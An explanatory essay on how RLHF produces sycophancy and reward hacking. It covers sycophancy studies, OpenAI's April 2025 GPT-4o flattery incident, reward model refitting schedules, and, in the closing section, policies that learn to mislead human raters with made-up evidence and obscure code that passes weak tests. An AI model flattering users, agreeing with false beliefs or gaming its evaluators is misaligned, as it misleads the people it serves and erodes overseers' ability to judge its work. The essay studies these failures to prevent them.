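Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", one of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

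"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human feedback encourages models to tell users what they want to hear. It used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. A logistic regression on those features predicted raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the probability that raters preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful responses.

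The second test used 266 common misconceptions. For each, the researchers generated 4,096 responses agreeing with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections gave no reasons, so the missing explanations may account for this result as much as the agreement does. The reward model usually scored corrections with explanations above the agreeing responses, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

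Optimizing against this reward model made some kinds of sycophancy less common with best-of-n and some kinds more common with reinforcement learning. The policy was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training had contributed.

This evidence is limited because agreeing with a user is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. It covered three datasets: the Anthropic data, in which crowdworkers play the user; Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers to their own prompts; and Community Alignment, with raters from five countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how often raters preferred the response that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one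 that agreed less.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is for agreement with claims that deserve it. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters strongly favored agreement with invalid moral claims, perhaps because they had made the claims themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But they didn't train any models on these comparisons, and a weak preference in the data can still have a large effect on a policy.

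Sycophancy persists in newer systems, but its rate varies widely. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that reward models could answer correctly, the models favored the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a single direction from the hidden state, which had worked for length bias, also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 assistants and found rates of inappropriate agreement from 0.2% to 48%. Putting a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points.

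### How a small tilt grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization makes agreement with mistaken users more common. For one prompt, let $p$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that agree with the user's false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those responses, and $m_0$ the average over the responses that correct the user. The exact solution of the training objective weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the share that agrees after training is

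$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

This is larger than $p$ exactly when $m_1 > m_0$, or equivalently, when agreement has a positive covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference policy's responses. With a strong penalty (large $\beta$), the condition reduces to agreeing responses having the higher average score.

Suppose 30% of the reference policy's responses agree with a mistaken user, and each of these scores 0.5 points more than any correction. With $\beta = 0.25$, the ratio $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{0.5/0.25} = e^2 \approx 7.39$, and the share becomes

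$$\frac{0.3 \times 7.39}{0.3 \times 7.39 + 0.7} \approx 76\%$$

An advantage of 0.5 means that 62% of raters prefer the agreeing response. The table shows how the initial 30% changes with this preference and two smaller ones.

| Penalty strength β | 52.5% of raters prefer agreement | 59% prefer agreement | 62% prefer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 38% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 47% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 39% | 64% | 76% |
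| 0.1 | 54% | 94% | 98% |

The two smaller preferences match Bhattacharjee's data. Raters chose the response that agreed more with the user 59% of the time in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data and 52.5% of the time in Community Alignment. These figures show that a preference this small could matter, but they don't measure the preference for agreeing with false beliefs, because many of those users were right.

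The reference policy's rate of agreement with a mistaken user limits how often the optimized policy agrees. If the starting rate were 1 in 1,000 responses instead of 30%, the calculation that gave 76% would give 0.7%. If raters instead favored corrections by the same 0.5 points, optimization would reduce the rate from 30% to about 5%.

Strong optimization can make a type of response less common even if it has the higher average score. Suppose that all agreeing responses score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 5. Agreement has the higher average, and with $\beta = 1$ its share rises from 30% to 32%. With stronger optimization, at $\beta = 0.5$, its share falls to 1.4% because the rare high-scoring corrections dominate. Agreement can dominate instead if a few flattering responses have very high scores.

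The researchers also traced the score advantage to the raters. If the reward model fits raters' choices exactly, then in each pair, the agreeing response's score minus the correcting response's score equals the log-odds that raters choose agreement, so the average gap equals the average log-odds. Agreement can therefore win most of the votes and still have the lower average score. For example, if it wins 60% of the votes on nine pairs and 1% on a tenth, it gets 54% of all votes, but the average log-odds are about −0.09.

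Shapira and colleagues measured the gap in practice using prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that put accuracy first, then scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they applied best-of-$n$ to another model's responses, sycophancy increased with $n$ on those prompts and decreased on the rest, as the theory predicts.

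The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. The two sets of instructions may have produced different tones or lengths, which could account for part of the gap. The reward models were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and their errors may not reflect what raters prefer.

### A penalty that stops the growth

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief. This multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. The share stays at $p$ if the result equals $m_0$, so the penalty should be

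$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example, $\lambda$ is $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$, which cancels the advantage and returns the share from 76% to 30%.

They also prove that this is the smallest possible correction. Of all policies that agree with the user no more often than the reference policy does, it has the lowest KL divergence from the uncorrected policy $\pi^*$. The reason is easiest to see by splitting the divergence into parts. If a policy $\pi$ agrees with probability $a$ and $\pi^*$ with probability $a^*$, then

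$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = a\ln\frac{a}{a^*} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-a^*} + a\,D_1 + (1-a)\,D_0$$

where $D_1$ and $D_0$ measure how differently the two policies distribute probability among the agreeing responses and among the corrections. The penalty is the same for every agreeing response, so it leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, and both $D_1$ and $D_0$ are zero. The remaining terms grow as $a$ moves further below $a^*$, so the best choice is to stop as soon as $a$ reaches the limit $p$.

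The researchers proved this result but did not train a policy with the penalty. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they suggest a single one that holds the average rate of sycophancy steady. Developers would still have to detect when a response agrees with a user who is wrong, and the policy could exploit the detector's errors. Even a perfect detector would only keep sycophancy at the reference policy's level, which may already be too high.

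### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of this problem is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

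OpenAI trains such updates on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The company did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

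Adding a new signal can increase flattery even if the old signal doesn't change. In an invented example, the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the new signal, from ratings, scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the frank answer leads by 0.5. If the two have equal weight, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. With 30% flattering answers at the start and $\beta = 0.25$, optimization reduces their share to 5% in the first case and raises it to 54% in the second.

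OpenAI's checks before the release gave conflicting signals:

- **Offline tests** of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.
- **A/B tests**, which gave the new version to a small number of users, suggested that they liked it.
- **Expert testers** did not name sycophancy as a problem, but some were concerned about the tone, and some said the model felt slightly off.

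OpenAI went ahead because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that the company had added to training. If those ratings favored flattery, a more flattering model would do better on the tests.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) late that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

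In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, steer training and system prompts away from sycophancy, and let users choose among default personalities. In a second account, on May 2, OpenAI announced changes to its release process. It would test for sycophancy before releases, treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a release, and give expert testers' impressions more weight even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates and promised to announce even subtle changes, along with known limitations.

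These measures address the failure to notice the problem more directly than they address its cause. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate rating if people eventually regret having been flattered, but some may never find out that the advice was bad. More personalization could make the problem worse, since user profiles increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 assistants that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested.

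### Whether to fix the judgments or the reward model

Shapira and colleagues attribute sycophancy to people's preferences rather than to a failure of reward modeling. But their theory assumes a reward model that fits those preferences perfectly, so it can't show that real reward models learned to favor sycophancy from raters.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found evidence that reward models misjudge what people prefer. On average across five exaggerated features (length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. If reward models are the source of the bias, developers can keep their raters and add training pairs in which the feature doesn't track quality. When the researchers added pairs in which the exaggerated response lost, the reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the disagreement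 remained, though people's own choices on such pairs are noisy.

If the bias comes from the raters' preferences, developers have to change how they collect judgments, for example by giving raters time and tools to check claims. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic reward models, because they are more likely to share a misconception in the prompt. The Chatbot Arena results fit this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

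Replacing human raters with a language model does not reliably remove these biases. In Bharadwaj's tests, language model judges preferred the flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, versus about 50% for people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, and some of these instructions rewarded validating the user's views. They chose 20 values likely to have this effect and trained a small policy on each. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions emphasized the value and 36.9% when they emphasized its opposite.

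A third possibility is that the reward model learns to favor agreement in general even though every judgment is sound and the model fits them all. This may happen if most users in the data are right, because raters will then correctly prefer agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking how often users' claims are valid and rebalancing the data to include enough cases where the better answer disagrees with the user.

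Matched pairs can help tell these explanations apart if ordinary raters and careful raters with access to sources judge the same pairs that the reward model scores. Where the reward model departs from the ordinary raters, the problem is the training data's coverage or the model's fit. Where the reward model matches the ordinary raters but the careful raters disagree, the ordinary raters' judgments need to change. On current evidence, the biases toward jargon and vagueness are mostly problems of coverage or fit. The preference for lists comes largely from the raters, and the preference for answers that endorse users' own moral claims probably does too. Length seems to be a mild human preference that reward models exaggerate.

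## Retraining the reward model on the policy's own outputs

Developers can also correct a reward model by collecting new comparisons of the trained policy's responses and fitting the model again. This usually helps but doesn't reliably remove the errors, because the new responses people compare come from the same policy that exploits those errors.

### Why a fixed reward model goes stale

Fitting keeps a reward model's errors small on average over the responses in the comparisons, which often come from the reference policy. Policy training then applies the scores to whatever the current policy writes. If $e(y)$ is the error on response $y$, the average squared error during policy training is

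$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e(y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,e(y)^2\right]$$

An error on a given response therefore counts in proportion to how much more often the policy now writes that response. Suppose 1 in 1,000 responses in the comparisons contains a made-up quotation, and training the policy raises that share to half. Errors on such responses now count 500 times as much as they did during fitting. A dataset of 30,000 comparisons, of two responses each, contains only about 60 of them, so the reward model may have learned little about them. This change in the mix of responses is called distribution shift.

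*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from Anthropic, measured part of the effect by splitting its comparisons in half, fitting a reward model to each half, then training policies against one reward model and grading them with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the grading model's scores fell below those of the model used for training. The true gap could be larger, since two reward models fitted to the same kind of data probably share some errors.

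The 2017 Pong policy that kept the ball in play forever had an out-of-date reward model. A beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so early clips show plenty of missed balls but hardly any winning shots. A reward model fitted only to those clips could learn that missing is bad without learning that scoring is good. Once the policy could return every ball, the reward model gave it no reason to do anything else. Christiano and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the policy had moved into new situations and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In their standard method, they collected comparisons throughout training, at a rate that halved each time the amount of practice doubled.

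### Three schedules

| Schedule | Responses that raters compare | What happens to the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Fit once | The starting policy's | It stays fixed while the policy trains |
| Refit periodically | The latest policy's, in large rounds | Developers train a new one each round, usually on old and new comparisons together |
| Update continuously | The current policy's, in small batches | It changes slightly after every batch, and so does the policy |

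Fitting the reward model once is the easiest to organize, because developers can request all the judgments in advance. With continuous updating, training has to wait for each batch of judgments.

Periodic retraining became common early. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Anthropic and Meta typically retrained weekly, with crowdworkers talking to the newest policies. For Llama 2, Meta started with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout.

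Anthropic's researchers noticed that their reward models were least reliable at high scores, and suspected a lack of data there. A policy trained to score well produces high-scoring responses, so the researchers had crowdworkers compare its responses, added these comparisons to the existing data, and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's responses less varied. To offset this, the researchers gave crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

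They tested the approach with two datasets. One contained about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of responses from early models. The other mixed about 15,000 of those comparisons with 15,000 of best-of-n responses and 15,000 of responses from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Since the datasets were the same size and the training settings were the same, the improvement must have come from which responses people had compared.

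Better responses are also harder to judge. The final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for responses from the early models, 70% for best-of-n responses and 67% for those from the trained policies. Crowdworkers' ratings of the new policies still didn't match the reward model's predictions.

New comparisons help only if they show what a good response looks like. Early in the project, many of Anthropic's policies answered any remotely sensitive question by urging the user to seek therapy or other professional help. Crowdworkers trying to provoke harmful behavior had picked the *more* harmful of two responses, so the reward model learned what to avoid but little about how to handle a difficult request well, and more comparisons of this kind would not have fixed that. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help,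 and planned to ask crowdworkers to pick the best response instead.

### What four rounds of refitting left over

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a fixed 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the rater. They collected its judgments on 1,000 prompts in each round. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. They varied which comparisons each new reward model learned from, how they combined it with earlier reward models, and where the policy started.

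Overoptimization shrank from round to round, mostly in the first three, but some remained after the fourth whichever options were used. Pooling all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. Part of that advantage comes from having more data, since by the fourth round the pool was four times as large as the alternatives.

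Restarting the policy from the original supervised model each round was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round, or from a blend of earlier versions, often failed to recover from early overoptimization. A refitted reward model can stop rewarding a flawed pattern, but a policy that produces little else has few better responses to learn from. Restarting avoids this problem but discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds.

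### Updating after every batch

Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared all three schedules in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A much larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real people's judgments, simulated the human raters. It sampled its choices from Bradley-Terry probabilities.

In the fit-once version, the rater compared only the starting model's responses. The periodic version collected 25,600 choices at a time, then retrained the reward model and policy from their original weights on all the choices so far. The continuous version updated both models after every 64 choices.

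A fourth method updated continuously and also selected which responses to compare. The policy generated sixteen responses to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predicted the rater's choice for every pair. The rater then judged the pair on which these predictions varied most. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, the method would choose a pair such as "positive" and "Neutral." over "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Christiano's team had tried a similar method with three reward models in 2017, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

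In DeepMind's experiment, a policy whose reward model was retrained on its outputs needed fewer than 20,000 choices to do as well against the starting model as a policy whose reward model was fit once did with 200,000.

Earlier continuous methods had a serious problem: after a certain number of batches, the policy's performance collapsed. Developers could go back to a version saved before the collapse, or delay it with a lower learning rate, but both gave a worse policy than DeepMind's solution, which was to add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the training signal. When the policy learns from response $Y$ paired with $Y'$, the signal becomes

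$$P(Y \text{ preferred to } Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

A positive signal makes $Y$ more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the reward model gives $Y$ an 80% chance of winning. Without the constant $\epsilon$, the signals for $Y$ and $Y'$ are 0.3 and −0.3, so training pushes $Y$ up as hard as it pushes $Y'$ down. With an example $\epsilon$ of 0.05, they become 0.35 and −0.25.

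The constant probably helps because lowering a response's probability doesn't determine where that probability goes. Some may go to text that nobody has compared, which is also a weakness of direct preference optimization. With the constant, training leans toward responses the policy has written. If the two responses are equally good, both become slightly more likely.

The tenfold saving is impressive, but the same simulator supplied the training choices and graded the policies, so a method that exploited the simulator's errors faster would look more efficient. The simulator's choices also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but people's choices may not. Human raters would introduce delays, because the method needs answers for each batch of 64 before it can select the next.

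Asghari and colleagues also predict a 1,000-fold saving: a million choices with their method should match a billion with the fit-once version. This is an extrapolation. They fitted each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ choices with the formula

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-k}$$

where $a$ and $k$ differ between methods. A billion is 5,000 times the 200,000 training prompts in the experiment, so small errors in $k$ matter a great deal. If the curves match at 20,000 and 200,000 choices, a 1,000-fold saving at a million requires the new method's $k$ to be about 2.2 times the other's. With a ratio of 1.8, the saving would be about 230-fold. The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate, given enough choices.

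### How a policy shapes its next reward model

Retraining can fail even when the new labels are accurate. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyze repeated refitting as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is the leader. Its responses become the data for the follower, a reward model whose parameters $\phi$ minimize the loss on that data:

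$$\phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_\phi L(\theta,\phi)$$

If $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the policy's average score minus the KL penalty, changing the policy affects $J$ in two ways:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The term $\partial J/\partial\theta$ is the ordinary policy update, with the reward model held fixed. The other term covers the policy's effect on the next reward model, and standard training leaves it out.

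Without that term, the policy moves toward any response that currently scores too high. The next refit may lower those scores, but by then the policy may have found other overrated responses. If the reward model is too simple to represent true quality, correcting one error can create another. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure "alignment collapse".

Their remedy is to put an approximation of the missing term back into the reward. In the simplest case, where the reward model learns from numerical ratings, the corrected reward is

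$$r(y) - \gamma\,\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r(y)\rVert^2$$

Here $U(y)$ is the true quality, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and the squared gradient measures how much training on a response would change its own score. Suppose response A has a true quality of 1 but scores 3, while B has a true quality of 2 and scores 2. Ordinary training favors A. If the squared gradient is 1 for both and $\gamma = 0.6$, A's reward drops to $3 - 0.6 \times 2 = 1.8$ and B's stays at 2, so training now favors B.

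Nobody knows $U$, so the proposed method uses the reward model's recent changes instead. If the latest update lowered a response's score, the method assumes that the response is still overrated and lowers its reward further. For comparisons, it applies the same idea to the gap between two responses' scores. In the language model experiment, this estimate was right 93% of the time about whether the reward model overrated or underrated one response relative to another.

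It is less clear that a policy with perfect foresight would be safer. In the theory, the leader maximizes the *next* reward model's scores, which can still differ from true quality. The exact term could therefore favor responses whose labels raise that model's scores in general, whether or not the higher scores are deserved. The practical correction considers only how a refit would change a response's own score, so it leaves out this incentive to manipulate the reward model.

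### Testing the correction

In an artificial test, the policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space where quality peaked at one known location. The reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units, fitted to the 50 most recent samples. With ordinary refitting, the policy approached the peak and then drifted away. With the correction, which used the true quality, the policy settled close to the peak.

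Two changes also made ordinary refitting work much better. Giving the reward model layers of 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, and keeping every past sample brought the policy close to the peak. Storing the latest 500 samples instead of 50 didn't reliably help. The benefit of keeping every sample fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooling old and new comparisons works best. Together, the results suggest that collapse is mainly a danger for reward models that are too simple or that are refitted without older samples.

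The other main experiment used a language model with 1 billion parameters. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short responses and learned to imitate the one with the highest reward. A frozen language model of the same size acted as the rater, comparing the chosen response with one it had written itself. Another model then judged the finished policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

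| Correction, compared with ordinary refitting | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the rater's judgments | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Using only the reward model's changes | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The 63.2% is not a fair measure of what foresight adds, because that version of the correction used the rater's judgments of all eight responses to each prompt, while ordinary refitting used one judgment per prompt. The extra information might have improved the policy under almost any method.

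The 54.6% win rate is the relevant result for developers, but it is weak. It excludes ties, which made up nearly half the comparisons, and counting each tie as half a win lowers it to 52.5%. The one-sided p-value was 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each figure also comes from one training run per method, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between runs.

The rater was also an odd substitute for people. It scored each response by how well it could predict the text, while the final test measured truthfulness. The researchers trained only the reward model's last layer, which limited how much retraining could correct it and may have made collapse more likely.

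The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss curves upward in every direction, so that there is a single best fit, but this is not generally true of neural networks. In the artificial test, the loss curved downward in at least one direction at all 81 points checked. Even so, the approximate correction pointed in nearly the same direction as one computed with the actual curvature.

### How an opening phrase gets locked in

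Repeated refitting can also preserve an error by removing the evidence against it. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus $b$ to every response that opens with "Great question!":

$$r(y) = q(y) + b\,f(y)$$

where $f(y)$ is 1 if the response has the phrase and 0 if it doesn't, and $q(y)$ covers everything else. For a comparison with score gap $d$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the bonus is

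$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\big(f(y^+) - f(y^-)\big)$$

If both responses open with the phrase, the last factor is zero, so the comparison provides no information about the bonus, whichever response the rater picks.

Suppose the bonus is 0.5 even though people are indifferent to the phrase, and 10% of the reference policy's responses contain it. The table shows what happens if developers fully optimize the policy at different penalty strengths, then collect 10,000 new comparisons of its responses. The last column gives the standard error of the refitted bonus, which is roughly $2/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons in which only one response contains the phrase.

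| Penalty strength β | Responses with the phrase | Comparisons where only one response has it | Uncertainty in the new bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 45% | 4,950 | ±0.03 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 1,080 | ±0.06 |
| 0.05 | 99.96% | 8 | ±0.7 |

The refit easily corrects the bonus in the first two rows, but in the last row it can't distinguish a bonus of 0.5 from no bonus. Once every response contains the phrase, even a million new comparisons would give no gradient to unlearn the bonus.

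The policy won't drop the phrase by itself either. The few responses it writes without the phrase score 0.5 points lower, so training makes them even rarer. Users may be tired of "Great question!", but raters can't show this when both of the responses they compare begin with it.

Training a new reward model from scratch isn't a dependable fix. If it learns only from the new comparisons, in which the phrase doesn't vary, the size of the bonus depends on whatever the base model happened to favor. If developers add the old comparisons, the phrase varies again, but those comparisons may have produced the bonus in the first place.

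It helps to include new comparisons in which only one response contains the phrase. Developers can pair the current policy's responses with those of the reference policy or an older version, delete the phrase from one response in some pairs, or include exploits that testers have found. It is better still to refit the reward model before the policy's responses become uniform.

Real training runs do lose variety in this way. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observed that late in training, a policy's responses to the same prompt became more alike and the reward model gave them nearly identical scores.

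### Who labels the new responses

Fresh human labels cost money and take time, so several groups have looked for substitutes. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note that open-source projects can rarely afford human feedback during training. They fitted a preference model to public datasets and used it to label each new round of responses. These labels cover the policy's current outputs, but refitting on them can't correct the preference model's errors.

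A reward model can also label responses for its own retraining, but this can reinforce its biases. Suppose two responses differ only in the opening phrase, and the reward model scores the one with the phrase 0.5 higher. If a share $p$ of the labels favors that response, the slope of the average loss with respect to the score gap is $\sigma(0.5) - p$. Human raters who don't care about the phrase split evenly, so the slope is $0.62 - 0.5 = 0.12$ and training narrows the gap. If the reward model's own ranking supplies the labels, they all favor the response with the phrase. The slope is then $0.62 - 1 = -0.38$, and training widens the gap.

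Labels that a reward model generates itself contain no new evidence about what people want. They can still improve the model if they extend its more reliable judgments to new kinds of responses, or if the model also receives some other new information. R2M, a method from Huang and colleagues, tries to supply such information by feeding the policy's hidden states into the reward model. At each step, R2M labels the response the reward model scores highest as the winner and the one it scores lowest as the loser, then updates a few added layers and the reward model's last layer. An extra term in the loss pushes the scores further apart.

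The table shows results for one of the two reinforcement learning algorithms tested. The chat figures are adjusted for length and come from an 8-billion-parameter policy. The summary figures come from a 2.8-billion-parameter policy.

| Reward model | Win rate in chat | Win rate for summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Given more training on existing labels first | 30.5% | 67.3% |
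| Updated on its own labels | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Updated on its own labels, with hidden states (R2M) | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating on self-made labels alone helped slightly in chat but considerably hurt summarization. Adding the hidden states helped in both. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the chat win rate fell to 25.4%, below that of the fixed reward model, so the states seem to carry useful information. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on unseen comparisons from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%.

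Huang and colleagues argue that spreading the scores apart doesn't exaggerate random errors, because these cancel out over many responses. Their argument doesn't cover consistent errors, such as extra reward for using a particular phrase.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVE, a method that improved a reward model without using hidden states or new human labels. SAVE adds a second output that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. It labels responses that score well above this prediction as good and those well below it as bad. It ignores the responses in between at first, then gradually includes ones closer to the prediction. The table gives average scores across six reward model benchmarks. For the self-labeling methods, a 4-billion-parameter policy supplied the responses.

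| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original reward model) | 76.0 |
| More training on existing comparisons | 76.4 |
| Self-labels: highest-scoring response against lowest | 76.1 |
| Self-labels: above or below the actual average score | 68.6 |
| Self-labels: SAVE | 77.3 |

The fourth row gives reason for caution, since a seemingly small change in how SAVE divides good responses from bad turned a modest gain into a loss of more than 7 points. The change seems small because SAVE's predicted average is itself fitted to the actual averages.

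The improvement was also smallest on PPE Preference, the benchmark based on real people's votes. SAVE raised accuracy there only from 68.4% to 68.6%, and with responses from a different policy it fell to 67.5%. Even so, a new policy trained with the retrained reward model won 54.2% of comparisons on a chat benchmark after adjusting for length, compared with 51.7% for one trained with the original reward model. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 33.9% and 30.2%. A language model judged both tests, so they don't establish that people would prefer the new policy.

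Self-rewarding language models, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, remove the separate reward model. One model writes responses, judges them and is trained on those judgments, and then the process repeats. Because the same parameters produce the responses and the judgments, every update to the policy also changes the judge. A preference shared by the policy and the judge can therefore grow from round to round without any outside check.

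Developers who use these methods can make that check with a modest number of new human comparisons, as long as the pairs still vary in the features the reward model might score wrongly and the policy hasn't changed how people judge. In the phrase example, 400 human comparisons in which only one response has the phrase would estimate the bonus with a standard error of about 0.1, which is small enough to detect an error of 0.5.

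## When the policy influences the people who judge it

New human comparisons can't correct a reward model if the policy has influenced the people who make them. A policy can raise its score without doing better work by making a poor answer look good, by changing what a person wants or reports, or by steering what the reward model learns to score highly. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score, including responses that mislead the person judging them.

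### Wrong answers that raters approve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could judge a policy's work before and after training. In a reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, it wrote a program. The researchers took the correct reading answers from several readers who had no time limit, and checked each program with an average of 34 tests. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten students with Python experience ten minutes to judge each program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests.

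Each policy had 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained two reading policies, one against a reward model fitted to judgments of this kind of answer and the other against a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

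| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the policies' accuracy, but people approved their work more often and got worse at spotting errors. People judging the policy trained on task-specific judgments were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Its arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, with more convincing evidence, some of it made up. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones passed the students' tests more often. The students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs,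 so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

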